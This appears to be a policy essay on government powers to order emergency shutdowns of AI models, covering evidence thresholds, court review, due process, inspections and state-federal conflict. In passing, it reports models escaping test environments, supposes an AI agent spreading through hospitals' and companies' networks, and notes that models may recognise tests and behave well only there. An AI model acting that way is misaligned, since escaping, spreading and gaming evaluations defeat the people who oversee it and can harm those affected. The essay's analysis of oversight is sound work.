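A test that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms when the fault it looks for is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a certain dangerous fault. A test detects the fault in 90% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 1% of those that don't. Among 10,000 models, ten would have the fault and the test would catch nine of them. It would also raise about 100 false alarms among the other 9,990. Only nine of roughly 109 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

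A second test can greatly change the strength of the evidence if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table uses the same reliability for both tests and the thresholds from the example above.

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | Three-day stop (needs 6%) | Five-day stop (needs 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.1% | No | No |
| One alarm | About 8% | Yes | No |
| Two independent alarms | About 89% | Yes | Yes |
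| One alarm, then a clear second test | About 1% | No | No |

A regulator who ordered a three-day stop after every alarm would be following the rule and still be wrong about eleven times in twelve, so an order that turns out to be unnecessary doesn't prove that the official who gave it was careless. The occasional $5 billion saving would pay for the mistakes, but companies and the public might stop trusting the regulator long before one came.

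### What inspection access is worth

A three-day stop after one alarm, without a second test, would prevent about $413 million of harm on average and cost $300 million, a net gain of $113 million. Inspectors who already have access to the model can run the second test immediately. If officials wait for that result and stop the model only after a second alarm, the average net gain rises to about $347 million, even though the second test misses one real danger in ten. Access is therefore worth more than $230 million in this decision, mostly because it avoids needless shutdowns.

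If the second test takes a day, officials could stop the model at once, test an isolated copy, and lift the order that evening if the copy passes. This yields about $255 million on average. Stopping first is better than leaving the model running during the test if waiting a day would reduce the share of harm a stop can prevent from 50% to less than about 38%. Officials should probably test first if they are worried about a flaw that few criminals know about, and stop first if an agent is already moving between companies' computers.

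Neither plan works if the authority has to negotiate for access. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms of access sixteen days after the July attack ended. Keeping a public model offline for that long, at $100 million a day, would cost $1.6 billion before the inspectors started work.

### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows how common dangerous faults are. If one model in 10,000 had the fault, a single alarm would mean about a 1% chance that the model had it. If one in 100 had it, the same alarm would mean a 48% chance. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports the governor's statement that models have escaped test environments in dozens of recent incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tests without an escape. Two independent alarms would make this uncertainty matter much less, because they would raise the probability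 to about 45% even if only one model in 10,000 had the fault.

But two alarms are often not independent, because both tests may use the same prompts or the same AI system to grade the answers. If a false alarm in the first test made a false alarm in the second 50% likely rather than 1%, two alarms would imply only about a 14% chance that the system is dangerous, instead of 89%. All-clear results can mislead in the same way if the model recognises both tests and behaves well in them. Pairing different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test and a search of the logs, is better than running similar tests twice.

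Irreversible harm causes a deeper problem, because officials could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. An expert group commissioned by Governor Newsom warned of "potentially irreversible harms" in June 2025, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A pandemic, for example, has no obvious dollar value. If officials valued the harm at $1 trillion, the threshold for a three-day stop would fall to 0.06%, below the 0.1% chance that existed before any test. The rule would then justify stopping a model, and stopping it again the following week, without any evidence about that particular model.

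Some researchers would rather set absolute limits, or "red lines", than calculate the cost of possible harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this work to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. With a red line, officials don't have to put a price on a pandemic, but they still have to decide whether a model has crossed the line, and their tests will still raise false alarms. A sensible compromise is to require some specific evidence about the system, however large the feared harm, but to accept weaker evidence when the harm would be permanent.

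Finally, harm may grow while officials wait. After one alarm, if each day of delay made another $2 billion of harm impossible to prevent, waiting would cost about $165 million a day on average, more than the $100 million a day that stopping would cost. Delay also raises the probability needed to justify a stop. If officials waited until a stop could prevent only a quarter of the original harm, the probability needed for a three-day stop would be 12% instead of 6%.

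### Thresholds that somebody else can check

Many developers have already promised to respond in particular ways if a model reaches a particular level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these promises "if-then commitments". Nvidia, for example, scores risk on a five-step scale and requires an independent committee to approve any model at the top step.

Companies' safety promises are sometimes vague about when they apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one framework that promised to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause. Perez points out that under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the company itself decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only two risk triggers that did not depend on the regulated company's own judgement.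 In South Korea, government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. In Vietnam, a transitional rule lets the authorities seek the suspension of older systems that they think could cause serious harm.

The American proposals give officials more guidance, but mostly about the size of the harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Both bills set a damage threshold of $1 billion, but neither specifies how probable the harm must be. If the other illustrative figures stay the same, a three-day stop would require a 60% probability of a $1 billion harm, compared with 6% for a $10 billion harm.

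Phrases such as "compelling evidence" in California's plan and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act's outline leave the same gap. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned trade post from Bureau of AI, objects that whoever holds the power would have to interpret such words under pressure. Writing a percentage into law would be false precision, since nobody can estimate p that well. But the law could require officials to record their estimates of all four quantities, with reasons, so that a reviewer could see which estimate was wrong.

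After the Fable order, the Atlantic Council published a proposal that would require officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a public model. They would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. Public criteria would distinguish a national emergency from a bug that a company can patch. The written finding is a good idea, but the word "ongoing" seems a mistake because it would make officials wait for harm to begin, even if a model were likely to cause a disaster within hours.

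### Why near misses matter

Reports of near misses are probably the best way to find out how common dangerous faults are, but many near misses go unreported. California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, and advocates of stricter rules want the definition to include events like the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Europe has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of code for programmers, and suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

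An updated version of the FRONTIER Act would widen incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI, although Broadband Breakfast had found no bill text by late November. The penalties would encourage reporting if they punished companies for hiding near misses, but companies would have a reason not to look for near misses if they could be fined for having one. The Atlantic Council similarly worries that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if that information can be used to restrict their models.

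### Milder measures and shorter orders

The 6% threshold applies when officials must choose between a full stop and nothing. Suppose they could instead disable the model's hacking tools, at a cost of $5 million a day, and still prevent 40% of the harm. Three days of this would be worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real were above about 0.4%, so a single alarm would easily justify it. Switching off the whole model would prevent another $1 billion of harm if the danger were real, but would cost an extra $285 million, so it would be worthwhile only above about 29%. With the milder measure available, one alarm no longer justifies a full stop, but two independent alarms still do.

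The AI Kill Switch Act mentions gentler measures for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk", according to the U.S. House of Representatives text, but the Secretary could not order any of them before an incident. A better bill would let officials order a light, reversible restriction when there is evidence of a credible risk and require stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

The length of an order should depend on the evidence too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends letting any worried member of staff start a halt, with increasingly senior approval for longer ones. A government could likewise begin with an order lasting only the few days needed for a good independent test. The Atlantic Council would let emergency orders run for 30 days before they needed new evidence, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days. On the illustrative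 figures, a 30-day stop would need a probability of 60% and a 45-day stop would need 90%, though officials could lift either order early.

When an order comes up for renewal, officials should disregard the money already lost and ask whether extending the order by a few days would prevent more harm than it would cause. If inspectors have had full access and found nothing, danger is less likely and the order should probably end. If the company kept them out, their failure to find anything proves very little. If the model fails the original test again, the law should count that as new evidence. Otherwise a company could leave the fault unfixed and wait for the order to expire.

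## Who should decide, and what should limit the power?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary would judge whether the evidence for an emergency order is good enough, and a company could challenge the order only afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill would leave that judgment to a federal judge. In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, called it "dangerously unclear" who should give such orders, what they should switch off and when they would be justified.

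### Asking a judge first

Federal judges serve for life, whereas the Commerce and Homeland Security Secretaries serve only as long as the president wants. A president could push a secretary to suspend a company's model because of a grudge, or to spare a friend's model. Voters may add to the pressure. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted development paused.

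The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence for involving a judge early. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". According to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*, Judge Rita Lin also pointed out that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. If officials had needed her approval, they would have had to write down their reasons before acting. Instead, the measures were in force for about four weeks before she first blocked them.

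Going to court first need not take long. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, compared the company's proposal to a 1970 workplace safety law that lets the Labor Secretary ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger at work. The judge can issue an order lasting up to five days before hearing from the employer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that this is still a plan to stop first and argue later, "with a fig leaf". The employer does get no say at first, but an official still has to give a judge evidence under oath.

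Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in its October letter to Governor Newsom. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026), outside evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI supported shutdown controls in its letter to the governor but did not propose court orders to block models.

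### Letting an agency act first

If an AI agent is moving from one hospital's network to the next on a Saturday night, officials may not have time to prepare sworn statements and find a judge. thezvi adds that workplace accidents are an ordinary kind of danger, whereas a loss of control over AI might be permanent. This is a strong argument for letting officials act without first going to a judge when a system is already loose, but it is weaker when testers have found a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, because a few hours in court would probably make little difference.

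Under federal law, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out at once, but a factory inspector can only warn people and recommend that the Labor Secretary go to court. Mine inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so they usually understand what they see there. No American agency has inspectors with comparable knowledge of AI developers. thezvi notes that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

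Judges know even less about AI, and one who has two hours to decide may simply believe the government's expert. A statute could reduce this problem by giving the court its own technical adviser from a panel chosen in advance. The agency's experts also can't protect anyone if its leaders ignore them or keep their findings secret.

Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, argued that the June order showed Washington improvising with a trade law. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion, and expected them to misuse it. Thierer is probably right about the first hours of an attack, when the developer will have to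 do most of the work. A government order matters more on the second or third day, if the developer refuses to act or has overlooked a copy of the system.

The best arrangement is probably to let an agency stop a model for about three days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. American surveillance law already works this way. The attorney general can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a judge within seven days. The government, rather than the company, should have to go to the judge, so that a small company does not lose its business because it could not find a lawyer in time.

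### When can the government act before a hearing?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Due process usually means a hearing first, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for more than a century.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. The warehouse refused to hand them over, so the city stopped its deliveries. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that officials could seize and destroy rotten food without a hearing because the owner could sue them afterwards. The officials would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

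*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the test that courts now use to decide whether the government must hold a hearing before it acts. George Eldridge argued that officials should have given him a hearing before they stopped his disability benefits. The Court disagreed after weighing three things: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. An order against a frontier model could cost its developer millions of dollars a day, and the evidence in the first hours may be poor. Both considerations favour holding a hearing first, but the government's interest will usually outweigh them if people could die before the hearing ends.

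*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the closest precedent for an AI shutdown order. A federal law required inspectors to halt surface mining at once if it put the public in imminent danger. Mining companies objected that inspectors had made mistakes, but the Supreme Court held that mistakes in particular cases did not make the whole procedure unfair. It upheld the law because Congress had defined the danger objectively, and because a mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court.

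In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators suspended a bank president after a grand jury had charged him with a crime. The Court accepted that he might have to wait 90 days for a decision on his challenge, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless. But in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court ruled against New York for suspending a racehorse trainer for 15 days without guaranteeing a prompt hearing. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered his case.

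An AI statute modelled on these cases would define the danger objectively and require a finding from someone other than the official who gives the order, such as an outside evaluator. It would also guarantee a hearing, within days, before someone who could lift the order, and some remedy if the order was wrong. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days for a hearing and decision is well within what the Court allowed in *Mallen*, though a month offline could ruin a small developer. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because it offers a quick answer only from the Secretary who gave the order.

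The company also needs to know what it is accused of and what the evidence is, because a hearing is little use if it has to guess. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, Anthropic said the June directive did not specify the government's national-security concerns.

### Searches without a warrant

Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court allowed the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry. The state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft and needed surprise inspections to prevent it. Its law also gave owners notice of what inspectors could examine, and limited when and where they could search.

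*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) had the opposite outcome. The city required hotels to show guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

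AI development probably does not belong on that list yet, since American developers need no licence and most of the rules they face are new. A licence would help, but it would be safer not to depend on the exception. Inspectors could instead serve a written demand and give the company a day to challenge it before a judge. In *Patel*, the Court said police who suspected tampering could guard a register until the hearing. Inspectors could likewise order a company to lock its logs and weights until its hearing. If lives are in immediate danger, an existing emergency exception lets officials search without waiting.

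The limits on what inspectors can see also affect whether a search is reasonable. Anthropic told California that outside evaluators should have access comparable to that of a bank's external auditors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). Anthropic would restrict their access to customers' sensitive data and to technical details unrelated to the risk. The second restriction could cause disputes, because investigators often don't know which details are related until they have seen them. A judge or an independent adviser should settle these disputes, rather than the company.

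### Trade secrets

A government that discloses a company's trade secrets may have to compensate the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when federal regulators used and disclosed its safety data. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. If Monsanto had submitted data while the law guaranteed confidentiality, disclosing it could be a taking that required compensation. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing how the law allowed the government to use it, because it had chosen to submit that data in return for permission to sell its product.

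An AI law should therefore specify from the start who may see a developer's secrets and what they may do with them. California's *SB 53* partly does this by exempting companies' incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public-records law.

Companies also have to explain which secret is at risk. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI had argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling was only preliminary, and a summary of data reveals far less than a model's weights would. But an inspector who studies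 the weights in a guarded room doesn't make them public, so a developer would find it hard to use *Monsanto* to claim a right to refuse inspection.

### Is a shutdown order censorship?

xAI also argued that the disclosure law violated its freedom of speech. Applied to a shutdown order, the argument has four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects a model's answers, either because users have a right to read them or because the developer has a right to shape them.
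2. An order to switch off a model suppresses those answers before a court has found any of them unlawful.
3. Such an order is constitutional only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling public interest.
4. Almost everything a model produces is harmless, so switching all of it off will rarely pass that test.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends the first step. He cites Supreme Court rulings on the right to receive information, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which protected the editorial choices of social-media companies. He argues that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails. The argument from users' rights seems stronger, because people use these models to learn about politics, medicine and many other subjects. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, also think that the First Amendment may give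 models' algorithms or outputs some protection, even though Scher works at an institute that has campaigned to halt the development of superhuman AI.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May 2026 that the White House's plan for reviews before release could lead to censorship and let officials use government power as a weapon, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch Over Speech* (2026). David Inserra likewise warned against onerous rules for "the tools of modern expression and knowledge" in the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert*, which concerned a Colorado law. The worry about reviews is reasonable, because a developer that needs approval for every model always has a reason to make its models give answers that officials like. An emergency order that expires in days gives officials much less of this influence, as long as they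 cannot keep threatening to issue another.

Defenders of shutdown powers can reject the third step when the order targets what a system does. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent this, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. Likewise, switching off an agent because it is breaking into hospitals has nothing to do with the essays it writes for other users. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used it. The Court applied a less demanding test because the government was worried about China collecting users' data, rather than about what users said.

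This reply is weaker when the danger lies in the answers themselves. If officials suspend a model because it explains how to make a virus more contagious, they are acting on the content of its speech. They might still win in court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A court would probably ask why the developer could not block only the dangerous answers. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* reports that Barthold himself accepts some room for regulation, although he calls it "narrow". His main examples of unlawful rules are bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from AI, which have little in common with stopping a cyberattack.

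The free-speech objection should therefore affect how Congress writes a shutdown power, but it does not rule one out. An order should name a specific danger, go no further than that danger requires, and reach a judge quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court ruled that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. If judges decide that switching off a model restricts speech in a similar way, an agency order that goes to court within three days will be much easier to defend than one that lasts 45 days.

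### Favouritism, secrecy and threats

Rozenshtein called the June order "standardless", and officials never explained publicly why they had singled out Anthropic. A suspension can also help a company's competitors. Congress's research service noted that restricting Anthropic's work could reduce competition in AI, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Officials should therefore have to make written findings under public criteria and explain why similar models can stay online. If they can't explain this, a judge would have reason to suspect favouritism.

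Independent technical advice would make those findings harder to invent. A small panel with no stake in the developer or its rivals could give its opinion within a day, and the agency would have to publish that opinion even if it disagreed. Anthropic's letter to California has useful ideas for keeping such advisers independent. Under its proposal, as reported by Infobae, developers would pay into a state-run fund, officials would grade evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and the state could assign evaluators by lottery or rotation. This arrangement is stricter than the payment rule in Anthropic's federal draft.

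Some secrecy is necessary, since a published finding could teach criminals how to exploit a flaw. The agency could publish a summary and give the full findings to the judge, congressional committees and company lawyers with security clearances. Indian states have often ignored their duty to publish internet shutdown orders, so an American law could make an order lapse if the summary did not appear within, say, two days.

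Threats are harder to control than formal orders because a company may give in before there is an order for a court to review. According to The Decoder, Anthropic alleged in its lawsuit against the Pentagon that officials had threatened both to conscript its technology as essential and to ban it as dangerous. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views they dislike, but that would not help a developer threatened over safety rather than speech. A simple precaution would be to require officials to record every request to withdraw or restrict a model and report those requests to Congress. Officials could still ask for favours informally, but they would know they might have to explain them later.

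An expiry date helps here too. If officials needed new evidence to replace an expired order, they could not use the old one as a permanent bargaining chip, the way the Commerce Department could with the June order.

### Who should pay for a mistaken order?

A company that loses weeks of business to a mistaken federal order may get no compensation. In March 1989 an anonymous caller claimed to have poisoned Chilean fruit, and the Food and Drug Administration reported traces of cyanide in two grapes. It kept all Chilean fruit off the American market for several days but found no more poison. Growers and importers sued, claiming that the agency's laboratory had been careless. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1995 because the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes decisions that involve official discretion. An order to suspend an AI model would probably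 fall under the same exclusion.

One argument for compensating developers is that the public benefits from the precaution and so should share its cost. Because dangerous faults are rare, even a sensible policy can produce many needless stops. But paying for all of them could make officials too reluctant to order stops, and would reward developers for releasing models whose safety nobody could establish. A fair compromise would cover a developer's direct losses if a judge found that officials lacked adequate evidence when they gave the order. The money should come from general government funds rather than the agency's budget. A developer that had withheld logs or hidden a fault should get no compensation.

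Users have even less protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their home's certification, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. Customers of a suspended AI model would probably be in the same position. Legion, which sued over the June order, complained that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A security executive told ITPro that smaller companies are especially exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

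A statute could give users the hearing rights that the Constitution doesn't. Hospitals and other essential services could apply for an exemption within hours, and any affected customer could send evidence to the judge reviewing the order. Compensating every customer would cost too much and take years. A more practical rule would require developers to refund customers for the time offline, and would include those refunds in the losses that the government repays after an unjustified order.

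### Washington against the states

A state and the federal government could disagree about whether to stop the same model, and they are already in conflict over AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money, including $1.8 billion for broadband in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump signs order to limit state AI regulations* (2025). The order could not cancel California's laws by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

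Governor Newsom responded to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic with the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which has the state's information security chief review new federal supply-chain designations. If he finds one improper, state agencies receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company. The order affects only what California buys, although Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026) described it as a way to "veto" the federal blacklist. California could not put a model back online that federal officials had lawfully suspended.

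The opposite conflict would be harder to settle. If California ordered a developer in San Francisco to switch off a model, people in Texas would lose it too, and the Pentagon might as well. Federal officials could argue that a state may not interfere with military operations, and a court would probably agree about the military's own copy. For everyone else, the outcome would depend on the laws Congress had passed. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules, but Cimino said the company would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in regulating developers' ability to shut models down.

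States may also get a similar result through the courts. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction against any further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If they win, a judge will restrict a national company's research without a new statute.

The advantage of letting states act is that a governor could stop a dangerous model even if the president was protecting its developer. But if all fifty states had this power, the most cautious one would decide for the whole country. Congress could let a state suspend a model for up to three days while the state asked a federal judge for a longer, nationwide order. The state would have to alert federal officials immediately, and they could support or oppose the order in court.
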